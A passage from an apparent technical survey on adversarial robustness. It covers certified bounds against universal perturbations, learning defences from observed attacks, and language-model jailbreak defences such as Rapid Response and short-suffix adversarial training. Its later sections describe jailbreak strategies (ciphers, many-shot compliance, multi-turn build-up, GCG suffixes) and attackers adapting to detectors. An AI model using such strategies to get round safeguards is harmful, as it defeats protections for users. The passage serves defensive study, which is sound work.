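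Even when the set of allowed modifications is known, RERM must find an exact minimum, because the counting proof requires every classifier to be right on every allowed modification of its own training examples. Adversarial training checks only the modifications its attack finds. If the attack misses one, a classifier can be wrong at zᵢ even though example i was in its training set, so an error there no longer shows that the example was left out. The published proofs don't show how the guarantee degrades when this happens often.

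In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier in H may have a high robust error. In the Bernoulli model of the previous section, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6 against strong enough attacks. With enough data, binomial bagging over linear classifiers would come close to the best of them or do better, but the theorem can't guarantee an error below 1/6. A defender can choose a richer class whose best classifier has a lower robust error, but d would then be larger.

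For neural networks, d is usually too large for the theorem to be informative. Networks of the size used on CIFAR-10 can fit random labels on its 50,000 training images, which suggests a VC dimension of at least that order. When d is as large as the number of examples, the bound on the error exceeds 100%. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out the 50-point robust generalization gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured.

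The gap appeared in single networks, each roughly comparable to one run of RERM, and in theory a single run can fail where a vote succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting. The answer depends on whether the networks fail on different modifications of an image, as the classifiers in the 2019 construction do, or on the same ones. Attacks that transfer between similarly trained networks are evidence that these networks fail on many of the same modifications.

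## Guarantees against universal attacks

Defending against only universal attacks is easier than defending against per-input attacks, because a single modification applied to every input can never succeed more often than the best modification chosen for each input. The defender needs only slightly fewer examples to test or train a model. The main benefits are that the defender can prove a stronger guarantee and the model keeps more of its ordinary accuracy.

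### Testing a finished model

Suppose the defender has a finished model and m fresh examples that played no part in building it. Let v* be the modification with the highest success rate A(v*) in the whole population. Nobody needs to know which modification this is. It depends on the model and the population but not on the sample, so for the purposes of the test it is an attack fixed in advance. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives

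P(A(v*) ≥ Â(v*) + t) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The highest success rate of any modification on the sample is at least Â(v*), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

max A(v) ≤ max Â(v) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With m = 150 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.1. If no permitted modification works on more than 12% of the 150 examples, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that none works on more than 22% of the population.

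The number of possible modifications does not appear in this bound. An attacker searching through 20-token strings needed thousands of tasks to rule out a string that had succeeded in training by chance. For the defender, such a string only makes the bound too cautious.

The excess caution can be large. On the worst-case construction by Yu and colleagues, a test with 48 tasks would give a result of 100%, although no string works on more than a tenth of the population. Testing on more examples reduces both this excess and the margin, because a single modification then has to work on more inputs at once.

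The examples must be fresh. If a defender compares K models on the same sample and keeps the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ), so choosing among ten models takes 265 examples instead of 150. A test against per-input attacks needs no more examples than a test against universal attacks, because Hoeffding's inequality also applies, with the same margin, to the share of examples on which at least one modification works.

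### Why a failed search proves so little

The bound requires the maximum attack success rate on the sample, or an upper bound on it. Red-teaming, in which testers search for attacks, gives the success rate of the best attack they found, which is only a lower bound on that maximum. Adding a margin to it does not give an upper bound on anything the defender cares about.

A search for universal attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of three such attacks on an image classifier trained on images attacked with FGSM. The universal attacks could change each pixel value by up to 80 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two of them lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to about 98%, but the third lowered it to 79.2%. A red team with only the first two methods would have reported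 a drop of about one point, and a fourth method might do more damage than the third. Testing on more examples would not have revealed the larger drop, because it only gives a more precise success rate for the attacks already found.

Sometimes the defender can compute the maximum exactly. Suppose a developer tries each of 1,000 known jailbreak templates on the same 150 requests, which takes 150,000 trials. If the best template works on 12% of those requests, then with 95% confidence no template on the list works on more than 22% of all requests. This guarantee covers only the templates on the list, which may not include a reworded version. The defender can't try all 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens or the infinitely many perturbations of an image, so for sets like these they have to prove an upper bound on the maximum.

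### Certifying a batch of images

Zeng and colleagues published the first method for proving such a bound for a trained network under universal perturbations. The bound holds for every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most a set amount.

For each image and each wrong class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The network is right as long as every margin is positive. How a margin depends on the perturbation v is complicated, because the network contains many ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The method encloses each unit's output between two straight lines, valid over the range of inputs the unit can receive, and carries these lines through the layers. This is called linear relaxation, and it produces a simple lower bound on each margin,

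margin ≥ a·v + b,

which holds for every permitted v. The numbers in a and b differ from image to image and from class to class.

A per-input certifier finds the worst v for each image separately, which is too pessimistic because a universal attacker must use the same v for every image. Suppose v is a single number between −1 and 1, and two images have the lower bounds 0.5 − v and 0.5 + v. The first bound fails only when v is at least 0.5, and the second only when v is at most −0.5. The per-input method certifies neither image, because each bound fails for some v. But no single v makes both bounds fail, so the network is certain to get at least one of the two images right.

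For a whole batch, the method searches for the single v that leaves the fewest images with a guarantee. This is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each image records whether it keeps its guarantee, and others pick out the wrong class that comes closest to outscoring the correct one. A standard solver finds the minimum. Describing the network exactly would require a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU unit on every image, but after the relaxation the number of such variables depends only on the number of images and classes.

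Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on batches of 100 images. For a four-layer network trained normally on MNIST digits, with changes of up to 6 per pixel value, the per-input method certified 69.0% accuracy and the universal method 78.7%. The largest improvement was for the same design after adversarial training, from 54.3% to 67.0% with changes of up to 32. On CIFAR-10, the improvements were between 3 and 4.5 percentage points wherever the methods certified anything. For a larger MNIST network, both methods certified 0% at 32, because errors from the straight-line approximations accumulated through the layers until they were too large for either method to prove anything. An attack on that network might still fail on some images.

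Zeng and colleagues extend a certificate from the batch to the population using the one-sided argument above, with Bennett's inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's gives a slightly smaller margin here. Using 1,000 images, they certify with 90% confidence that the four-layer MNIST network correctly classifies at least 84.73% of the population under any universal perturbation of size 6. Their margin at that sample size is about 3.5 points, so the certified accuracy on the sample was about 88%. With 100 images, the margin is about 11 points, and the guarantee from a typical batch would be only about 68%.

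The certificate does not depend on where a perturbation came from, so it also covers backdoor triggers within the permitted size. These are patterns that an attacker has trained the network to respond to by tampering with its training data. The certificate gives no useful guarantee against a bright sticker, because the method can certify only trivial results when pixels may change by any amount.

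### Certificates beside attacks

Zeng and colleagues also certified and attacked the same networks, so their results show how far certified accuracy can be from accuracy under attack. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks.

| Training | Largest change | Certified accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, per-input | 16 | 30.7% | 98.8% |
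| Interval bounds | 16 | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | 80 | 0% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial, per-input (FGSM) | 80 | 0% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial, universal | 80 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Interval bounds | 80 | 40.7% | 94.8% |

Sampling error aside, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns, which are 68 points apart for the first network. The certificate might be loose, the attacks might be weak, or both, and the defender can't tell which from these two figures.

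Training with interval bounds narrows the range. It computes the lowest and highest values each unit could take under any permitted change, and trains the network to keep the correct class ahead even in the worst combination of those values. This tightens the bounds, which makes the network easier to certify. At the larger size, only this network has a certificate above zero.

Zeng and colleagues label these results as CIFAR-10, but the accuracies look more like those for MNIST. Xu and Singh list an accuracy of only 48.94% for interval-bound training on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8. The comparison between certificates and attacks does not depend on which dataset was used.

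### Tighter bounds and small batches

Later verifiers are designed to lose less precision in the relaxation. When a ReLU unit's input may be positive or negative, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on its output, and the best slope depends on the property being proved. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) tunes the slopes for several images together to help prove that no single perturbation makes the network misclassify all of them. Banerjee and Singh prove that their verifier, RACoon, is always at least as precise as the method of Zeng and colleagues. In four tests on pairs of images, tuning the slopes jointly proved that no single perturbation fools the network on both images, which tuning them separately failed to do.

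When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can also split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, since the unit is exactly linear in each. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe RABBit, which does this for universal perturbations. Their own verifier instead splits on the difference between a unit's values in two runs of the network, and it outperformed methods that split on individual units across 817 problems. Those problems concern global robustness, a limit on how much the network's output may differ between any two similar inputs, so it is not yet known whether the improvement carries over to universal attacks. Fukuda and colleagues call this area of verification much underexplored.

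These methods take a lot of computation. RACoon's tests used batches of 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images, and the method does not scale to networks for ImageNet. A single batch of 20 has a margin of 27 points at 95% confidence, but a defender can combine many small batches. If the attacker may choose a new perturbation for each batch, it can still use v* every time, so the average of the batch maxima is at least Â(v*) on all the images. Xu and Singh prove the corresponding result for a complete dataset. The one-sided bound therefore holds with m equal to the total number of images, and for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images the margin is 1.2 points.

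The resulting maximum is looser because the certificate also covers an attacker who switches perturbations between batches. With batches of one image, it becomes an ordinary per-input certificate.

### Learning a half-space that resists shifts

In training, the defender chooses the model as well as testing it, so the bound for a single finished model no longer applies. Linear classifiers show why universal attacks need not raise the number of examples. A linear classifier divides the inputs into two half-spaces by the sign of w·x + b, and a fixed shift v turns this score into

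w·(x + v) + b = w·x + (b + w·v).

This is the score of another linear classifier on the original inputs, with the same weights and a different constant. A sample large enough to estimate the errors of all linear classifiers to within ε at once is therefore also large enough to estimate their errors under every shift to the same accuracy.

The learner can then choose the classifier whose worst training error over the permitted shifts is lowest. Its worst true error will be within 2ε of the best achievable. This requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of linear classifiers. That is the same order as in ordinary agnostic learning, and it does not depend on the size of the permitted shifts.

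This again compares worst cases over distributions. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, the classifier learned from one example was nearly perfect without an attack. At the larger attack size, the most damaging fixed shift causes an error of about 49%, even though a fixed shift works on only one of the two classes. So on that distribution, withstanding universal attacks also takes more data than ordinary accuracy does.

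Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, give the condition for other classes. They combine every classifier in H with every modification the attacker may use, and treat each combination as a classifier of unmodified inputs. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of this combined class. If there are N modifications, that dimension is at most of order d + log N. For 20-token strings, log₂ N is about 300, which adds little if d, the VC dimension of H, is already in the thousands.

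The combined class is no larger than H if the classifiers can absorb the modification, as linear classifiers can. So can a neural network whose first layer may use any weights and constants, because shifting the input has the same effect as changing the constants in that layer. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the examples, but their proof does not cover these in general, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights and constants at every position in an image and so cannot absorb a pattern that varies across the image.

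When the modifications are less structured, the combined class can have a far larger VC dimension than H. For any k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 whose combined class has dimension at least k, and on which every proper learner needs a number of examples proportional to k. The construction resembles the class on which proper learners fail under per-input attacks, except that each modification moves all the inputs at once.

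They left open whether improper learners could do better. The bagging results of 2026 imply that they can in the realizable setting with finitely many modifications. If a model withstands every modification on every input, it also withstands an attacker who chooses a different modification for each input, so the learner can use a method for per-input attacks and needs only the ordinary number of examples. This reasoning fails when some error is unavoidable, because a per-input learner then aims for the best robust error in H, which can be much higher than the best error under a universal attack.

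### Certified training against shared perturbations

The theory gives no useful sample sizes for the networks people use, and the practical question is what a defender gains by training against the weaker attacker. Xu and Singh's CITRUS is the first certified training method designed for universal perturbations. It takes five images at a time and finds a separate harmful perturbation for each. It then trains the network to classify each image correctly under the perturbations found for the other four. The idea is that a universal perturbation has to harm several images, so a pattern that harms only one is not worth defending against.

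For each combination of image and perturbation, the training applies interval bounds to a small box of values around the perturbed image. These boxes do not fill the permitted region, so training alone does not certify the network. After training, RACoon certifies the network in batches of five. The next table compares CITRUS with the best accuracy and the best certificate among three per-input methods, IBP, SABR and TAPS. These two results sometimes come from different methods.

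| Data and largest change | Accuracy without attack: CITRUS | Best per-input method | Certified universal accuracy: CITRUS | Best per-input method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the full range | 99.27% | 99.23% | 98.41% | 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the full range | 99.04% | 98.75% | 95.61% | 95.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45% | 79.76% | 66.98% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12% | 52.82% | 39.88% | 41.57% |
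| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62% | 28.98% | 26.27% | 24.71% |

Almost all of the benefit is in accuracy on unattacked images, which rises by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation size. The certificates are about equal, though the best per-input method is ahead at that size. Batches of five may understate the advantage of CITRUS because they allow a new perturbation every five images. A certificate for larger batches would be closer to the attack CITRUS trains for.

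In a further test on CIFAR-10, Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation back into the training. Accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The stronger defence thus gave up accuracy almost entirely for protection that is not needed against a universal attacker. CITRUS takes four to five times as long to train as SABR, and Xu and Singh warn that it could give a false sense of security where per-input attacks are feasible.

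Universal adversarial training, which trains on attacks without computing bounds, keeps much more accuracy. The best version that Xu and Singh tested classified 94.91% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but RACoon could certify an accuracy of only 1.51% under changes of up to 8. As with the larger MNIST network, the low certified figure doesn't show that attacks succeed. On this dataset, a defender who wants proof currently gives up about 30 points of accuracy on unattacked images.

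### Language models

Certificates for language models cover a much milder threat. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against random typos and formatting changes in classification tasks. Under their looser requirement, they certified between 8% and 32% of prompts on average, depending on the model and the kind of change. After they corrected the average shift that these changes cause in the model's outputs, they certified 14% to 64%.

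Even for a certified prompt, the guarantee allows up to a tenth of the random changes to cause failure. An attacker who chooses the change needs only one that causes failure, and the same change might work on many prompts. Zhou and colleagues state that the perturbations they study are not adversarial.

The last table lists what a defender can conclude from each kind of evidence. Results apply to the population only if the examples are fresh draws from it and the defender has added the margin for sampling error.

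| Evidence | Modifications covered | Inputs covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming that finds no strong attack | Those the testers tried | Tested examples, or the population with a margin | No upper limit on the best attack |
| Exhaustive test of a list | Everything on the list | Tested examples, or the population with a margin | An upper limit for the best attack on the list |
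| Per-input certificate | Every permitted modification, chosen for each input | Tested examples, or the population with a margin | An upper limit on robust error, and so on universal attacks |
| Universal certificate | Every permitted modification, shared across a batch | The batch, or the population with a margin | An upper limit on universal attacks only |
| Sample-complexity theorem for universal attacks | Every permitted modification, fixed for all inputs | The population | Worst error close to the best in the class, which may itself be high |
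| Certificate for random changes | Random draws from a stated distribution | Certified prompts, or the population under further assumptions | A limit on how often random changes cause failure, not on chosen ones |

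## Learning a defence from examples of attacks

A certificate covers only the modifications that the defender has described in advance. Often the defender can't describe them and knows only the attacks that have already happened. The sample then includes attacks, and the question is how many the defender must see before the unseen ones fail.

### Learning from an attacker's successes

In their 2021 paper on unknown perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues give the learner access to an attacker instead of a description of the set. In one version, the learner deploys a classifier, sees each input the attacker modifies, finds out its correct label afterwards, and can then update the classifier. The goal is to limit the total number of successful attacks.

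Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024, and the class H contains 1,024 rules of the form "output +1 if x is at least t, otherwise −1", one for each t from 1 to 1,024. Only two inputs occur naturally: 0, with label −1, and 1,024, with label +1. The attacker can change 0 into any number below a particular t, which the defender does not know, and 1,024 into any number from t upwards. Every rule in H labels the two natural inputs correctly, so learning to classify unmodified inputs is trivial, but those inputs give no information about t.

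The defender can find t only by being attacked. Its best plan is to deploy the middle rule among those still possible. A cautious attacker then uses the number right next to the deployed threshold, which reveals only whether t is higher or lower. Each successful attack therefore eliminates about half of the remaining rules, and after at most ten successes only the right rule is left.

The Littlestone dimension extends this count to other classes. An opponent presents points one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the opponent then announces the true one. At least one classifier in H must fit all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on every learner. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, because the opponent can choose each point based on the earlier labels, whereas shattering uses points fixed in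 advance. The 1,024 threshold rules have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension 10.

In the realizable setting, Montasser and colleagues prove that the number of successful attacks against a suitable learner is at most the Littlestone dimension of H. This is because some classifier in H labels every allowed modification correctly, so each successful attack counts as a mistake in the game just described. The limit therefore holds for any perturbation set, even if the attacker changes tactics.

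They also prove a lower bound for the threshold rules. For any learner, some attacker can succeed at least five times, even if the learner knows the distribution of unmodified inputs exactly and so can't benefit from more unmodified examples.

If t can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and in the worst case no number of observed attacks is enough. The same is true of linear classifiers. But if the perturbation set is known, the worst-case formula for a class of VC dimension 1 gives about 112 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, with constants set to 1.

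Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of attacks is finite but not small. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,073 adjustable numbers. If each takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^98,336 such classifiers. A learner that predicts by majority vote of the remaining classifiers eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so at most 98,336 attacks succeed. For a language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the same argument gives a limit of 112 billion.

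### When the attacker changes

For a defender who prefers to finish training before releasing a classifier, Montasser and colleagues first assume a perfect attack oracle. Given any classifier and any labelled example, the oracle returns an allowed modification that makes the classifier err, or correctly reports that none exists. The learner asks the oracle to attack each training example, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and repeats until the oracle finds no more. This takes on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and at most L times as many calls to the oracle. The resulting classifier is robust to the entire perturbation set.

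For a more elaborate learner, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d* instead of L, but the number of calls is exponential in a polynomial of d and d*. The bagging methods of 2026 could probably improve on this, because they use the perturbation set only through RERM, which the simple procedure above performs if its updates always produce a member of H.

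The oracle is a strong assumption, because whoever builds it has to know the perturbation set, and finding a successful modification whenever one exists is generally intractable. Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider an imperfect attacker that misses some modifications. The learner keeps each classifier until an attack on a fresh example succeeds, and stops once a classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. With L = 10, the learner produces at most 11 classifiers. A classifier on which the attacker succeeds more than 5% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 141 independent attacks. By the union bound, stopping after a run of 141 therefore gives 99% confidence that the attacker succeeds on the final classifier at most 5% of the time. This takes at most 1,551 attacks.

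This guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't learn or adapt. Someone who studies the released classifier and designs a new attack is effectively a different attacker, and may succeed far more often. The live version covers attackers who adapt, but it limits how often they succeed and not when, so a defender who has blocked nine attacks may face the tenth years later. The limit is also of little use if a single success would be a disaster.

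Both guarantees also assume that some classifier in H withstands everything the attacker does. Montasser and colleagues leave open what happens without this assumption, except when the oracle is perfect.

### Attacks stronger than those in training

A defender who has trained against small changes to an image may later face larger changes or changes of another kind. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) bounds the resulting loss of robustness. Suppose the defender trains against a perturbation set S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The gap between the average worst-case loss under T and the robust training loss under S has two parts. The first is the robust generalization gap (measured here in loss), which shrinks with more training examples. The second comes from the difference between S and T and would remain even with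 unlimited data.

The bound on this remaining part depends on how much an attacker can change the model's features, the internal values h(x) from which its last stage computes an answer. Dai and colleagues define the variation over T as

V(T) = E[max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖],

where x₁ and x₂ range over all the modifications of an input that T allows. They prove that the average worst-case loss under T exceeds the one under S by at most ρσV(T). Here σ is the fastest rate at which the last stage's output can change with the features, and ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is simple. The most damaging modification in S and the most damaging one in T both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the variation allows.

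The defender can't compute V(T) without knowing T, but can compute V(S). A low V(S) helps if the same increasing function of V(S), starting from zero, is an upper bound on V(T) for every model in the class. With linear features, for example, doubling the permitted length of a perturbation exactly doubles the variation. A defender who has seen no attacks can't use this method, because S then contains only the unmodified input, so V(S) is always zero and generally implies nothing about V(T). No one has proven whether such a function exists for neural networks, but a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation that Dai and colleagues measured on 315 versions of trained ResNet-18 networks.

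They then added a penalty on V(S) to adversarial training. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker may use either the attack from training or the new one. "All attacks" also includes recolouring and attacks under a second limit on total length.

| Training | No attack | Attack from training | Changes of up to 12/255 per pixel value | Warping | All attacks |
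|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Same, with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Total length up to 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Same, with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

Without the penalty, robustness to one kind of attack gives almost no protection against warping. The penalty helps considerably, but it lowered the first network's ordinary accuracy by ten points, and an attacker who can choose freely still defeats both networks on more than 87% of images. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly.

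### One example of each jailbreak strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that a single example of a jailbreak strategy can help a chatbot developer considerably in blocking similar jailbreaks, whereas the results discussed so far suggest that learning a defence from attacks takes many examples. The paper assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the fact, for instance by reviewing outputs.

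The researchers attacked GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct with six jailbreak strategies. One strategy, for example, hides the request in a cipher, another fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and a third leads up to the request over several turns. Each target had a guard model that screened incoming prompts. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and harmless prompts.

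Peng and colleagues tested the updated guard on new requests that used the same strategies, and on unseen variants of those strategies. One variant replaced the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes with Morse code, and another encoded the messages of the multi-turn attack. Averaged over the three targets, attack success fell by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) for the same strategies and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) for the variants. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, perhaps partly because its training included harmless prompts from the dataset used to measure refusals.

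Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both kinds of test, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard trained on the single examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. The language model that writes the imitations has already learned a lot from its training about which prompts resemble each other, whereas the learners in the theory of Montasser and colleagues use no prior assumptions about the perturbation set. Text filters written by a language model also worked well on the original strategies, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the variants.

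The researchers chose the variants themselves, and each closely resembles a strategy the guard had seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many strategies a defender must see before the guard can block a wholly new one. The attackers also didn't tailor their prompts to the updated guard, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it.

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that training a model on varied combinations of these skills improves its resistance to unseen jailbreaks. If new strategies mostly recombine old skills, the number of attacks a defender must see depends on the number of skills, which may be far smaller than the number of strategies. By contrast, *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine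 Learning, proposes a method that needs no examples of attacks. It argues that existing steering defences, which adjust a model's internal state to make it refuse, fail because they rely on a fixed set of known jailbreaks.

Other defences keep learning, as Peng and colleagues recommend. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its knowledge of attacks from feedback and detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten families. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard on attacks from a program that keeps generating new ones, and the guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. These overall detection rates don't show how detection depends on the number of attacks seen, and neither experiment replicates the test with one example per strategy. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to a jailbreak detector could still get past it.

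### Short suffixes and long ones

Some attacks differ from those in training mainly in length. Longer adversarial suffixes tend to work better, but they are harder to generate for training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on suffixes with a length of order √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

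They prove a theorem about a much simpler system, a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem, each consisting of an input with p coordinates and the correct answer, and the model must answer one more. The attacker adds M further examples to the end of the prompt and may shift the input of each by a limited distance. The model trains on suffixes of length M_train and then faces suffixes of length M_test. If neither length exceeds a constant times N, and the permitted shift is of order √p, the average squared error under attack is at most of order

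p + p²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

The last term contains (√M_test / M_train)⁴, so if the test suffixes become four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffixes keeps the term the same. This is the square-root rule, which holds for a fixed prompt length N because the term also grows with N².

The theorem doesn't show that the trained model is robust in absolute terms. Before simplification, the bound is always at least twice the mean squared length of an input, which is four times the error of a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero. The trained model also learns from an upper limit for the true loss, averaged over all possible problems, so the result concerns the length of the suffixes, not how many the defender needs.

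The experiments with real language models are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. The success of GCG attacks correlated with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training, with coefficients above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

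These correlations support the general idea more than the square root. Success rises with the length of the test suffix and falls with the length of the training suffix, so it would probably also correlate with M_test / M_train. A better test of the square root would compare several exponents.

The benefit also varied with the attack. For two other methods of finding suffixes, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. Two more methods almost always failed after the training, whatever the length. Against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the whole request, training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes lowered it only to 55%. Using longer suffixes in training evidently adds little protection against attacks that use no suffix.

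### New tasks without new attacks

A defender may also want to reuse robustness learned on old tasks when a new task comes with no examples of attacks. Kumano (October 2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that this is possible for a family of classification tasks. A transformer with linear attention first trains on attacked inputs from many tasks. For a new task, it receives a prompt with ordinary labelled examples and must classify an attacked input without changing its parameters.

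Each task consists of two Gaussian clouds, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, but the noise may be stronger in some directions than in others. All tasks share the same clouds up to a random rotation. The attacker may shift the input by any vector up to a fixed length, which must be shorter than the distance from the origin to a cloud's centre. The transformer also needs enough layers, at least as many as there are distinct noise levels among the directions that help to separate the clouds. Finally, training must find the best parameters within a certain size. Under these assumptions, the robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible robust error by an amount of order

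1/√T + 1/N,

where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of examples in the prompt. Both must grow for the guarantee to approach the optimum.

Ordinary training can't achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples, if the attacker has any power and there are at least two distinct noise levels. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the second feature gets ten times the weight of the first. An attacker who shifts inputs by 0.129 raises this classifier's error from 8% to 31%. The best robust classifier adds a constant to each variance before dividing. Here the constant is 0.1, which makes the two weights equal. Its error is 14% without an attack and 18% under attack. Adversarial training teaches the transformer to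 add this constant, and the prompt provides the other information the classifier needs.

The correction depends on the size of the attack, so the theorem covers new tasks but not new kinds of attack. The transformer also still needs more ordinary data for robust classification. Kumano shows that to come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, it needs one example in the prompt for ordinary classification but on the order of √p examples for robust classification, where p is the number of coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth for a classifier trained on a single task.

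Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. These transformers are small, and Kumano notes that nobody yet knows whether the approach is practical at the scale of modern foundation models.

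## The argument that defenders need more samples than attackers

Many people think that defending a model takes more data than attacking one. The argument for this has five premises, some of which have little to do with data.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| An attack is a simpler object than a classifier | Samples |
| An attacker can live with modest success, while a defender needs failure to be rare | Samples, and queries if the attacker tries repeatedly |
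| The attacker moves second | Knowledge of the threat |
| The attacker can test attacks on the target at will | Queries |
| Defence costs more computation | Computation |

### Short attacks and large models

A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits to write down, far less than a language model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing it. Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, holds 5.4 billion bits, or 18 million times as much as the string.

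The union bound converts these lengths into sample sizes, because b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ different objects. About 10,560 examples are enough to measure the success rate of every string of this length to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. For the same accuracy and confidence on the error rate of every model of this size, 187 billion examples are enough.

This compares attacking a model with training any model, robust or not. An undefended network of the same size has the same capacity and the same bound of 187 billion. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the worst case over distributions, robust training needs at most a constant factor more samples than ordinary training. Most defenders also start from a model that someone has already trained.

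Attacks aren't always simpler than classifiers. A universal perturbation for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, only one fewer than a linear classifier for the same images, which has 150,528 weights and one constant. Hayes and Danezis trained a network to generate their perturbations.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of examples needed. On the two Gaussian clouds, one example was enough to set all 3,072 weights of an accurate classifier, and eight were enough for a robust one. Measuring a finished model's error to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 185 fresh examples, however many parameters the model has.

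### Modest success and rare failure

A jailbreak can be very useful to an attacker even if it works on only one request in five, but a safeguard with that failure rate is weak. This difference does raise the number of examples a defender needs. The table shows by how much, for a class of VC dimension 10 and 99% confidence. The first two columns of sample sizes use the optimal rates for robust learning with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the number of fresh examples that a finished model must handle with no robust failures, which is about ln(1/δ)/ε.

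| Permitted error ε | Learning, realizable | Learning, agnostic | Testing, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | 1,461 | 46 |
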